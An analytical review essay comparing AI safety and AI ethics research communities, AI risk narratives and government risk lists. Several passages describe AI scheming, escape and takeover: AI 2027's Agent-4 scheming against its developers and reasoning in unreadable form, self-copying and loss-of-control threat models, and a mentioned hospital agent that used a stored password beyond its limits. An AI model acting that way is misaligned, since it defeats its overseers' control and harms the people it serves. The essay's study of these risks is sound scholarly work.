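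Hobson (2023), in *Existential security*, describes the field as also narrow because its researchers, though they call it interdisciplinary, have engaged relatively little with sociology, social theory or critical studies of security. Researchers from those disciplines are more common in AI ethics.

### How Roytburg and Miller sorted the papers

AI safety researchers mostly study control, robustness and catastrophe, while AI ethics researchers mostly study fairness, accountability and present harms. The names are misleading, since longtermism is an ethical position and a biased medical system can be unsafe.

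The two communities often explain the same failure differently. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to look for a social system that reproduces old inequalities. Roytburg and Miller set out to measure how far apart the communities are, and concluded that there is a "schism".

The study began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover general AI and machine learning, five cover language processing, and three specialise in ethics, fairness, or secure and trustworthy machine learning. The 2025 papers from two of the largest, NeurIPS and ICML, were not yet available.

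Roytburg and Miller then wrote lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and kept every paper that matched at least one, but many of these papers were irrelevant. In a test on 225 hand-labelled papers, the safety list caught 91 percent of the safety papers and the ethics list caught 80 percent of the ethics papers, but the false-positive rates were 41 and 56 percent. The true performance may be worse, because the test papers came from the same surveys as the keywords. To filter out irrelevant papers, Roytburg and Miller used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to screen the remaining titles and abstracts and remove papers whose main contribution was neither safety nor ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

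The language model's decisions seem fairly reliable. In a sample of 120, the two human checkers agreed with it on 109 and 113, and with each other on 111. The paper reports the agreement between the checkers as a Cohen's kappa of .925, but that is the raw agreement rate, 111 out of 120. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, so the real kappa must be lower.

After this step, the keywords determined each paper's label. A paper that matched only safety keywords was "pure safety", one that matched only ethics keywords was "pure ethics", and one that matched both was "mixed". By this method, 45 percent of the papers were pure safety, 46 percent were pure ethics and 9.5 percent were mixed.

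Some of the keywords don't clearly indicate which community a paper belongs to. "Explainability", "testing" and "validation" are on the safety list, while "transparency", "hate speech" and "copyright" are on the ethics list. A paper on how a bank should explain a refused loan could count as pure safety if its abstract used "explainability" and no keywords from the ethics list.

### What does 83 percent homophily mean?

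Roytburg and Miller linked authors who had written a paper together and reported that 83.1 percent of the links joined members of the same group, a measure called homophily. They included only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in their collection.

The 83 percent should be compared with what chance would produce, because many links would fall within a group even if people ignored the groups entirely. The network includes 1,233 pure safety authors (55.1 percent of the two groups combined) and 1,003 pure ethics authors (44.9 percent). If they chose co-authors at random, the chance that both people in a pair were safety authors would be 0.551 × 0.551, or about 30 percent. The chance that both were ethics authors would be about 20 percent. The unrounded figures add up to about 51 percent. The observed 83 percent is still much higher, but the groups are less separate than that figure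 alone suggests.

This calculation leaves out the biggest group, the 2,328 mixed authors who make up the other 51 percent of the network. Authors are usually mixed because they have written at least one paper on each side or one paper that matched both lists. The 83.1 percent figure seems to leave them out too. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 percent of safety authors' links go to other safety authors, and 68.2 percent of ethics authors' links go to other ethics authors. If there are 100 links between safety authors, the first percentage implies 36 links from safety authors to people outside the group. If all of those go to ethics authors, the second percentage implies 77 links between ethics authors. In-group links would then be 177 of 213, or 83.1 percent, which matches the published figure. By the paper's definition of homophily, the three figures are consistent only if the network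 has two groups and no links to mixed authors.

Leaving out the mixed authors creates another problem. As Roytburg and Miller describe their labels, a pure safety author has never written a paper with an ethics keyword, and a pure ethics author has never written one with a safety keyword. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author therefore can't have written a paper together, because it would have changed at least one of their labels. Homophily among pure authors would be 100 percent by definition. Perhaps the software assigned each mixed author to the nearer side, or used looser labels than the paper describes. The conference proceedings version links to the code and data, so readers could check. Either way, the figure does not support their statement that over four in five collaborations are between authors who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics.

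Another problem with labelling authors by their papers is that co-authors get their labels partly from their joint work. Suppose two researchers each write two papers, one of which they write together, and toss a coin to decide whether each paper is about safety or ethics. If the joint paper is about safety, neither can be a pure ethics author. The two will often get the same label even though neither prefers colleagues from one field.

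Roytburg and Miller tested their results against two null models, artificial networks that show what chance alone would produce. One kept the network but shuffled the labels among the authors, and the other kept each author's number of links but changed whom the links went to. The real network had significantly higher homophily than both. But both models break the connection between a joint paper and its authors' labels, so we would expect this result even if researchers had no preference for their own field. A fairer model would shuffle the topics among the papers and then recalculate the authors' labels.

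Roytburg and Miller's second network largely avoids this problem. Each paper gets its label from its own text, and two papers are linked if they share an author. Homophily is 71.2 percent, against a benchmark of 50 to 52 percent, depending on whether one counts papers or links. This is better evidence that researchers tend to stay on one side.

Among people with two or more papers in the collection, 51 percent have used terms from both lists. If they had picked their papers at random, the share would be nearly 60 percent for people with two papers and higher for those with three or more, so researchers do specialise.

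"Schism" implies something stronger than the specialisation that is normal in science. Someone who writes a paper on robustness or interpretability will probably write another on the same subject, but few people would say that those two subjects have split into hostile camps. Showing that safety and ethics are unusually far apart would require the same measurement for other pairs of subjects at the same conferences.

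### Do a few people hold the two sides together?

Roytburg and Miller also report that contact between the communities depends on very few people. For every safety author and ethics author whom the network connects, they found the shortest chain of co-authors between the two. The best-connected 5 percent of authors appear on 88.1 percent of these chains. (The abstract attributes this to 5 percent of papers, but the results are for authors.)

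| Measure | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Chains through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 5%, after removing the 100 best-connected authors | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |

When the "safety" and "ethics" labels are shuffled, the top 5 percent still carry 86.4 percent of the chains. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific authors connect almost everyone, and very little comes from the divide between safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller also stress that the top 1 percent's share falls to zero once they remove 100 authors, but the same happens in both null models.

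Their measurements of distance also show a modest separation. Within five steps, 16.9 percent of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author are connected, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels are shuffled. The figure is 23.6 percent for pairs of safety authors but only 15.0 percent for pairs of ethics authors, so an ethics author is slightly more likely to be within reach of a random safety author than of a random colleague in ethics. Ethics therefore looks too scattered to be called a tight camp. At seven steps, the separation between the communities is no longer statistically significant.

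These findings apply only to conference papers. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints, forum posts and company reports, where much of the writing about catastrophic risk appears. Including them could make the communities look further apart, because few ethics researchers write for the safety forums. It could also reveal more variety within the safety community. *From paperclips to bombs*, a computational study of how one online community discusses AI risk, found that attention moved towards more tangible risks after the release of ChatGPT. Most authors wrote about the full range of risks and did not divide into camps. This is evidence about disagreement within that community, but not about its contact with AI ethics.

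### Who connects the institutions?

A smaller study covers the safety community alone. For *What holds AI safety together?* (2026), social science doctoral students at Columbia University collected 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. They chose the papers by hand to represent the work that people in the field consider most important. They began with landmark papers, followed discussions on forums and social media, and checked their choices against four expert reading lists.

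More than 95 percent of the authors belong to one connected network. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each produced more papers than any other institution, but they rank well below the elite universities in centrality because their staff mostly write with one another. Companies, universities and non-profits still collaborate a good deal. The students report an assortativity of 0.087, on a scale where 0 means that institutions choose partners without regard to type and 1 means that they work only with their own type. On the same scale, Roytburg and Miller's figures come to about 0.66 for authors and 0.40 for papers. The networks are too different for a strict comparison, but sorting by subject in Roytburg and Miller's network is clearly stronger than sorting by type of employer in the students' network.

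The students attribute much of the mixing to people who change jobs. Fewer than 10 percent of the authors list different affiliations on different papers, but this group makes up over 60 percent of the top quarter by betweenness, a measure of how often a person lies on the shortest chain between two others. Most of this group moved between universities and industry in mid-career.

Some of that result is automatic. An author with only one paper in the collection can't list different affiliations on different papers, and her betweenness is zero because that paper already links all her co-authors to one another. With 1,815 authors and only 200 papers, most authors probably have just one. The students would need to compare the movers with other authors who have two or more papers to find out whether changing jobs matters in itself.

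Readers of the post raised other doubts. One pointed out that the fellowship programme MATS alone has contributed to about 185 papers, nearly as many as the whole collection contains. Such programmes borrow mentors from other institutions, and fellows may give their university as their affiliation, so universities could look more central than they are. The students agreed that they needed to check this. Another reader objected that papers chosen from one community's reading lists will reflect that community's view of itself.

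### Do the two communities study the same problems?

People who rarely write together may still work on the same failures. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers are the proceedings of the AIES and FAccT conferences since 2018. AI safety has no comparable conference, so the safety papers came from an earlier review and from the publications of 35 organisations and some individual researchers.

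One of the two authors read the abstracts in random order and gave each paper up to three categories, chosen from a list of 60 kinds of risk for ethics papers and 56 for safety papers. The same author then repeated this using both lists for every paper, which shows where ethics researchers work on "safety" risks and vice versa.

Only the ethics researchers paid much attention to software that manages employees, climate and environmental inequality, or people who cannot appeal an automated decision. Systems that improve themselves, AI agents that collude, and tampering with the signals that reward a system during training got much attention only from the safety researchers.

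They found seven areas of overlap: explaining how systems work, specifying what they should do, benchmarks and reproducibility, weak governance, unclear sources of data, differences between training data and real conditions, and malicious use. Safety and ethics researchers usually approach these areas differently. When real conditions differ from the training data, for example, safety researchers ask whether the system still performs well, and ethics researchers ask whether it is still fair. In the hospital case from the first section, both would want to know why the agent used a stored password, but a safety researcher might look inside the model, while an ethics researcher might ask who was accountable.

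Roytburg and Miller's keywords hide some of this common ground. They put "explainability" on the safety list and "transparency" on the ethics list, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both communities work on making systems understandable. The safety papers they studied also often discuss accumulative risk, which is serious harm that builds up from many smaller harms without one decisive event. This differs from the usual image of a field concerned only with sudden catastrophe.

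Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also converted each title and abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the safety and ethics papers year by year. The texts have become more alike, mostly because safety papers have moved towards the average ethics paper. They warn that AI writing tools may explain part of this by making researchers' prose more uniform.

The way they collected papers limits what they can conclude about the communities. They assigned papers to ethics by conference and to safety largely by organisation, so a paper about extinction at FAccT would count as ethics. The ethics collection also omits philosophy, law and social science published outside those conferences, and the safety collection omits blog posts.

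Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend "critical bridging," in which safety and ethics researchers state where they disagree and work together on the problems they share. They contrast it with attacking the other side, ignoring it, or holding separate sessions at the same conference. Their categories overlap enough to provide common material for joint projects, but the overlap doesn't show that joint projects would produce better research. To find out, someone would have to compare papers by mixed teams with papers on the same problems by only safety researchers or only ethics researchers.

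## What does each main AI risk narrative say will go wrong?

Researchers often compare AI risk narratives by discourse analysis, the study of how texts define problems, assign responsibility and make some responses seem natural. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared *The Problem* (2025) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by Marc Andreessen and the *DAIR Research Philosophy* (2022). They looked for prominent organisations with manifesto-style texts, and chose MIRI as the largest and most established organisation concerned with existential risk and DAIR as a well-known one among critics of AI. Accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, have few formal organisations, so they chose an individual, Andreessen, to represent that group.

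Oldenburg and Papyshev examine what future each text's writer imagines, who wins and loses in it, what part science and technology play, and how much people can still influence the outcome.

MIRI expects an AI far more capable than people to pursue its own aims, which could cause human extinction as a side effect. Whoever controls such a system might gain power for a while, but everyone would eventually lose. MIRI proposes a global "off switch" for the development of superintelligence. Andreessen sees stagnation as the danger. He believes that technology can solve every material problem and that markets spread the gains. DAIR's members expect AI to entrench existing inequalities unless the people it affects gain power over it. They want research to start from what communities need and participants to be paid for their work.

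The writers also disagree about who should decide. MIRI relies on international coordination, Andreessen on entrepreneurs and DAIR on marginalised communities.

Some of these differences come from genre. MIRI's text is a forecast with policy demands. DAIR's text describes how an institute wants to conduct research, so there is little reason for it to include a forecast. Comparing MIRI's forecast with one by DAIR's members would be fairer.

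Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts are deterministic because each writer describes a future that only the writer's own remedy can change. But most warnings have this form, and an engineer who says that a bridge will collapse unless someone repairs it is not a determinist. Their evidence better supports the narrower claim that each writer treats one remedy as the only adequate one. They also describe critical scholars inconsistently. In a single paragraph, they associate these scholars with the view that governance is futile and credit them with informing the European Union's AI Act.

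### Larger samples and other groupings

Three manifestos can't represent three fields, so Bareis, Ackerl and Heil's *AI going rogue?* (2026) is useful for its larger sample. They searched two academic databases for work on AI and existential or catastrophic risk, then removed duplicates and screened the results, narrowing 233 items to 81 peer-reviewed papers. Almost none of these papers discussed the conditions that an uncontrollable AI would depend on, such as chips, investment, infrastructure and politics. Most treated AI as an independent agent whose abilities keep growing.

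Their sample has its own limits. It includes only papers in English, and they acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. They also say that the discussion lacks insights from the humanities, although several of the papers they discuss are by philosophers, including Kirk-Giannini, who co-wrote *What Is AI Safety?*

Analysts disagree about who belongs to which camp. Bareis and colleagues place Andreessen among the longtermists who encourage alarmist claims about AI, while Oldenburg and Papyshev describe him as the main opponent of such claims. The second description fits his manifesto much better, since he treats worry about existential risk as harmful to progress.

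Gilardi, Kasirzadeh and colleagues list four narratives in *We need to understand the effect of narratives about generative AI* (2024). Three of them roughly match Oldenburg and Papyshev's groups: existential risk, "effective accelerationism" and "real, immediate societal risks". People who hold the last view worry about harms such as deepfake pornography, unequal access to AI and environmental damage, and consider existential risk a distraction. One example is *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), in which AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group based in Germany, argues that longtermism and effective altruism receive outsized resources because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions.

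Supporters of the added "balanced risks" narrative want governments to deal with existential and immediate risks together. This narrative has no failure mode of its own, so it is more a position on governance than an account of what will go wrong. Accelerationism is also a poor fit among AI risk narratives, because the harm accelerationists fear comes from having too little AI.

According to a summary from a co-author's university (Hertie School, *Anita Gohdes*, 2024), Gilardi and colleagues suspect that commercial, political and other interests lie behind these narratives, and that the dominant narratives could distort research priorities. They present this as a reason for independent research, not as a finding.

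### Catastrophe without a takeover

Some accounts describe present harms leading to catastrophe, a possibility that the usual contrast between extinction and present harm leaves out. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), by Gilardi's co-author Atoosa Kasirzadeh, is the best known of these and distinguishes decisive from accumulative catastrophes. In a decisive catastrophe, a single overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, ends or permanently disempowers humanity. In an accumulative one, harms such as manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption weaken institutions until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a collapse. On this account, someone who studies disinformation may also be studying existential risk.

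*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) develops a similar idea about interacting crises. Its argument depends on three claims: that AI will cause several distinct harms, that these harms will interact to do much more damage than they would separately, and that the total will be large enough to cause or constitute a catastrophe. The second claim is the most distinctive. Suppose that AI-generated disinformation would do 10 units of damage alone and an AI-assisted biological attack would do 20. The claim requires that the two together do far more than 30, which might happen if the disinformation leads people to distrust health officials and refuse a vaccine.

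Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI pursues one goal without limit. Many takeover stories assume otherwise, and he shows that someone can doubt those stories and still worry about catastrophe.

He claims that a polycrisis is plausible enough to examine, much as NASA studies how a mission could fail, but not that it is likely. He also deliberately leaves out cases in which AI helps defenders more than attackers. That omission is reasonable for describing a danger, but it makes the argument a poor guide to how likely the danger is, because interactions can also reduce harm. For example, better cyber defences would also make surveillance by hackers harder.

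In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and five co-authors describe how people could lose control without a hostile AI or a sudden crisis. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives both some reason to serve people's interests. If AI systems do more of people's work, that reason weakens. Competition then pushes each company and government to rely on AI even more, and people gradually lose the means to change course. The argument depends on whether voting, law and ownership would still protect people once their labour mattered little. Kulveit and colleagues think these protections rest partly on human participation.

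Slow failures are harder to test for than sudden ones. A company can test whether a model is able to copy itself to another server, but no test of a model would reveal that voters were losing influence over their government. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, lists sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. Chin included the sudden kind because leading AI companies already assess their models for the abilities it would require, and the gradual kind because people increasingly regard it as credible.

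### Ordinary technology and colonial patterns

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, rejects the idea that AI is exceptional and compares it to electricity and the internet. They expect large effects, but over decades, because organisations take time to change how they work and are especially cautious where mistakes can kill. Their concerns include accidents, misuse and growing inequality. They want governments to make society more resilient, and they oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, which they think would make society more fragile.

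Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with MIRI mostly about how quickly a capable AI system could gain power. If a system could gain great power before hospitals, banks and armies adopted it, slow adoption would offer little protection. Both accounts come from the United States. Narayanan and Kapoor worked at the same Princeton centre as Ahmed and colleagues, who studied AI safety as an epistemic community.

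Decolonial writers trace present inequalities to colonial rule. In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac argue that AI can repeat colonial relationships. Their examples include poorly paid data workers in poorer countries, companies that try out systems on populations with weak legal protection, and rich countries that write most of the rules and ethical guidelines others are expected to follow. They see the failure as dependence and extraction, in which one group supplies labour, data or test subjects while another takes most of the benefit and makes the decisions. This can happen even when a system works exactly as its developers intended.

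Mohamed and Isaac worked for Google DeepMind in London and Png was at Oxford, so a count by affiliation would list this account as British and partly corporate. It would leave out that Mohamed grew up in South Africa and co-founded the Deep Learning Indaba, a network for African machine learning researchers.

### The narratives compared

| Narrative | Who or what causes the harm | Failure mode | Who is harmed | Time scale | Remedy | Main authors in the works above |
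|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | AI far more capable than people, and the race to build it | Loss of control | Everyone | Soon, perhaps suddenly | International halt or strict limits | MIRI (US) |
| Accelerationism | Regulators and sceptics | Stagnation from too little AI | Everyone who would have benefited | Now and later | Free markets, little regulation | Marc Andreessen, investor (US) |
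| Immediate societal risks | Companies and institutions that build and use AI | Bias, surveillance, exploitation, deepfakes | Mainly marginalised groups | Now | Regulation, community control, refusal | DAIR (mainly US), AlgorithmWatch (Germany) |
| Balanced risks | Both advanced AI and present users | No single one | Everyone, some groups sooner | Now and later | Joint governance of both kinds of risk | Academics, including at Carnegie Mellon (US) |
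| Accumulative risk | Many smaller AI harms | Institutions weaken, then a shock causes collapse | Some groups first, then everyone | Gradual, then abrupt | Reduce present harms and watch how they combine | Carnegie Mellon (US) |
| Interacting crises | Misuse, accidents and economic change together | Harms make one another worse | Everyone | Coming decades | More study of how the harms interact | Oxford (UK) |
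| Gradual disempowerment | Competition to replace people with AI | People lose influence over institutions | Most or all people | Gradual, no fixed date | Measure and protect human influence | Charles University (Czechia), Montreal and Toronto (Canada), others |
| AI as normal technology | People and organisations that misuse AI or adopt it badly | Accidents, misuse, inequality | Users, workers, the public | Decades | Resilience | Princeton (US) |
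| Decolonial accounts | Companies and states that repeat colonial patterns | Dependence and extraction | Formerly colonised countries, minorities | Past and present | Shared power over design and rules | Google DeepMind and Oxford (UK) |

The last column makes it unlikely that a writer's country determines which failure she describes, although it is not a count of who holds each view. Writers in the United States produced several of the most opposed accounts, and employees of a leading AI company helped write one about exploitation by such companies. The column does not rule out the weaker theory that working in a few rich countries makes some failures easy to overlook.

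Texts often combine narratives from several rows. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) notes this overlap and offers a "spotlight analysis" instead of a systematic map. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) uses large-scale text analysis and interviews to follow debates that span narratives like those of Gilardi and colleagues.

Much of the argument about extinction may have less to do with values, although Oldenburg and Papyshev think the camps hold conflicting visions of society. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used several language models to break down the opinions of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises. They collected 1,943 conclusions, of which 209 concerned existential risk, and paired every optimistic conclusion on that topic with every pessimistic one by a different speaker. In 82 percent of the 9,182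 pairs, the two conclusions were incompatible. The figure was 37 percent for jobs and 26 percent for human relationships.

The disputes about existential risk came mainly from different forecasts and beliefs about causes. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

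All those pairs come from only 193 conclusions, reached by guests whom one host chose. Speakers also left 42.5 percent of their value judgements unstated, so the language models had to infer them. People like DAIR's members, who question why extinction is the topic, would contribute little to a comparison of optimists and pessimists about extinction. Among those who accept the topic, though, the results suggest that evidence about AI systems could matter more than speakers' values.

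### A close reading of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) turned the existential risk narrative into a story with dates and characters. The AI Futures Project published it in April 2025. Among its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, Eli Lifland is a forecaster, Thomas Larsen did research at MIRI before founding a policy group, and Romeo Dean was studying at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text in a livelier style. His announcement on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, also lists Jonas Vollmer, an investor whose firm put money into Anthropic early on, as part of the team. The authors' listed employers and universities are mostly American.

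*AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Eli Lifland and his coauthors call it their best guess, not a recommendation. When they published it, they thought artificial general intelligence was most likely to arrive in 2027, though their median estimates were somewhat later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Adding detail makes a story less likely to come true, but it gives people a definite hypothesis to examine.

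AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its own AI systems to speed up its research. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal one of them, Agent-2. By September, OpenBrain has built Agent-3 and then Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person, and the company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 has aims that its developers didn't intend and is willing to scheme against them. The story has two endings. In one, the race with China continues and AI systems eventually kill almost everyone. In the other, the Americans slow down and rebuild their systems, and a small committee ends up with enormous power.

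Very few people make decisions. On the American side they are OpenBrain's leaders, the President, his advisers and defence officials. On the Chinese side they are the General Secretary, other party leaders, the intelligence agencies and DeepCent, China's leading AI company. Other countries mostly react, if they appear at all:

- Russia tries to steal Agent-2 and fails.
- Britain has an agreement to examine OpenBrain's models before deployment, but the company decides that internal use doesn't count, so London learns nothing.
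- America's closest intelligence allies, including Britain, get limited access to Agent-3 in August 2027, when Washington wants their goodwill in case of conflict.
- Taiwan makes most of America's AI chips, and Chinese officials discuss blockading or invading it, but no Taiwanese official makes a decision.

Up to September 2027, no European Union institution and no government in Africa, Latin America or South Asia makes a decision either. By then American companies have 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, China has 10 percent, and everyone else has the remaining 20 percent, but nothing they do with it affects the plot.

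The plot requires four things to happen. AI systems must become able to do most AI research. Training must fail to give them the goals their developers wrote down, because it rewards answers that look honest wherever nobody can check them. The systems must also start to reason in a form that people can't read. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that if the systems still reasoned mostly in faithful English, misaligned goals would be much easier to notice and the story would be more optimistic. Finally, the American and Chinese governments must fear each other enough to continue AI development. In the story, Chinese officials want an arms control treaty, but their approaches to American diplomats don't produce one.

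The story includes other failures, but they don't drive the plot. A smaller model could help amateurs design a biological weapon, but its safeguards withstand attempts to get around them. People lose jobs, and the White House responds with retraining and unemployment insurance. OpenBrain pays billions of dollars to people who record themselves carrying out long tasks, but the story doesn't say where they live or how the company treats them. A decolonial writer would probably have made them central characters. AI uses 38 gigawatts of power worldwide in 2026, but the environmental effects play no part in the plot.

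The authors' American careers may explain some of these choices, but so may their assumptions about where the computers are. *AI 2027* also gives chips, electricity and geopolitics a large role, so Bareis and colleagues' complaint that existential risk papers ignore such things doesn't apply to it.

### The same format, written from Europe

A group of AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors borrowed the format for *Europe 2031* (2026), and they thank Kokotajlo and Larsen in the acknowledgements. The 18,000-word story came out on 11 June 2026, according to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*. It begins in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and ends in March 2031, when Europe has almost lost the ability to decide its own future.

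Writers concerned with European sovereignty largely share the San Francisco view that AI will soon transform economies and warfare, and they say that Silicon Valley's predictions have proved far more accurate than those of European sceptics. But the main failure they foresee is that Europe will lose its sovereignty because its politics are slow and complacent. Their remedy is for Europe to gain leverage over the countries and companies that lead in AI. Decolonial writers also worry about dependence, but they want to change the relationship between strong and weak, whereas these writers want Europe to be strong.

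In The Parliament Magazine's *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute Europe rejected the story's portrayal of European policymakers as completely naive about AI. Daan Juijn, who co-wrote the story, defended the group's proposal to work with American companies on data centres. He said that few European firms can build them at scale, and that in the worst case Europe could cut the power to those on its territory.

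*Europe 2031* also shows why leaving a risk out of a story is weak evidence that the writers overlooked it. Its authors say they deliberately focused almost entirely on sovereignty and that some of the subjects they barely mention may be more pressing. They see a serious chance that misuse, concentrated power or misaligned AI will lead to disaster, possibly extinction. Some of them contributed to the core writing team of the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review of such risks.

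Juijn's other work shows the same pattern in a single author. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and two colleagues, July 2025) sets out five possible futures, ranging from a plateau in AI progress to systems that automate their own improvement, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe*. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, December 2025) called for a European preparedness plan. Six months later, he co-wrote a story about one future, intended to shake Europe into action. The emphasis probably changed more because each text had a different purpose than because of Juijn's background, although his employer and co-authors had also changed.

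## How do governments and other policy readers shape which risks are named?

*Europe 2031* addresses particular readers, and so do officials. Officials' readers include companies that must obey a rule, judges who may have to interpret it, and rival governments. The risks officials name depend partly on what those readers can do.

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a review of academic papers, quotes the European Union's AI Act, which defines systemic risk as "a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of ..." and has a significant impact on the EU market. General-purpose models, like those behind chatbots, can do many kinds of task. The impact can come from the models' reach or from harm to health, safety, security, rights or society. The Act's drafters had a legal reason to begin with the market, because the law rests mainly on the EU's power to regulate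 its single market. Someone worried about extinction would be unlikely to begin there.

### What official documents put first

The Act's Recital 110, which is explanatory and not binding, gives examples of risks, starting with major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, and illegal, false or discriminatory content. It then lists risks that "international approaches" have identified, including weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves.

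This second list includes the phrase "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same words appear in the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes. The United States, China and the EU all signed that declaration. A copied phrase is much stronger evidence than a similar theme that lawmakers took up a narrative, though it doesn't show who first proposed the wording.

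The EU's 2025 code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, is more selective. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is in the recital but is not one of the four.

American documents have changed more abruptly. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered weapons and cyberattacks, but also bias, privacy and harm to workers. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) observes that the new administration avoided the word "safety" and quotes Vice President Vance as saying that "the AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety."

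In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework for managing AI risk. It also asked government testers to examine the most capable models for national security risks, such as cyberattacks and help with building weapons. The official list of risks changed within one country, so an author's nationality would have been a poor guide to either version.

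China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the national standards committee TC260 published in 2024 and revised in 2025, covers unreliable models, leaked data and misuse. The first version also warns that AI systems might one day acquire resources, copy themselves and try to take control from people. China's binding rules for companies focus more on what people read and say. One requires developers to get an extra ethics review for systems "capable of mobilizing public opinion and guiding social consciousness".

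India hosted the February 2026 summit in New Delhi and called it the AI Impact Summit, whereas the first in the series, at Bletchley Park, was called the AI Safety Summit. The Indian organisers grouped the work under people, planet and progress. "Safe and trusted AI" was one of seven themes, and others covered skills, social inclusion and wider access to computing power. Under this framing, the main risk is that most of the world could be left out of AI's benefits.

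### Counting the risks in policies

The phrase about public opinion comes from *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), which systematically compares such documents. It builds a risk taxonomy, a list of categories for sorting individual risks, from eight government policies and 16 company policies. The government policies come from the EU, the United States and China, and the company policies come from nine AI model developers.

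The researchers read every line by hand, without language models, and recorded each risk that a policy explicitly named. They then merged different wordings of the same risk. OpenAI, for example, banned tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified professional, while Google banned unlicensed practice of any profession. The researchers recorded legal, medical and financial advice as risks common to both policies, and accounting as one that only Google named. They sorted the resulting 314 specific risks into 45 groups, then combined these into 16 larger groups and finally four broad headings.

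| | Groups named, out of 45 | Named there but not by the other two | Legal force in mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 23 | Exploiting people's age, disability or social situation | Privacy law in force, AI Act not yet |
| United States | 16 or 20 | Harm to workers' rights and jobs | Mostly voluntary |
| China | 23 | Disrupting social order; damage to honour and reputation | Binding on companies |

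The paper counts 16 American groups in the text but 20 in a caption. It also says the three jurisdictions share seven groups but then lists ten, including privacy violations, discrimination, automated decisions and unsafe autonomous operation. The shared groups could make up nearly two thirds of the American list (ten of 16) or about one third (seven of 20), so the claim of a "global consensus" depends heavily on which numbers are right.

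Much of the EU's list of 23 groups has no legal force. Some groups appear only in recitals, and the AI Act attaches mandatory requirements to just seven. The researchers suggest that policymakers often impose only restrictions that companies can feasibly follow.

Binding rules seem to influence company policies more than a government simply naming a risk does. DeepSeek and Baidu, the two Chinese companies in the sample, cover over 90 percent of the risks in China's rules for generative AI. They are also the only companies in the sample whose policies cover unfair market practices, although all three jurisdictions name that risk. Harm to workers appears in Biden's order but in no company's policy. The influence of binding rules is only a reasonable guess, because the sample includes just two Chinese companies.

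A longer list of risks isn't necessarily better. The researchers note that Chinese regulators' efforts to prevent risks such as "undermining national unity" amount to censorship.

The taxonomy also covers loss of control poorly because of the documents it draws on. Most of the company policies list what customers may not do with a model, so they mainly cover misuse. The researchers left out the separate policies in which companies say which dangerous abilities would stop them from releasing a model. In the hospital case, the taxonomy has a category for a contractor who let an agent run unsupervised, but no obvious category for the training that taught the agent to ignore its limits.

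These choices affect research. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a safety test for AI models, is built on the same 314 categories, so it has no category for a risk that no government or company in the sample named. Other researchers have used the taxonomy to code news coverage.

### The same word with different meanings

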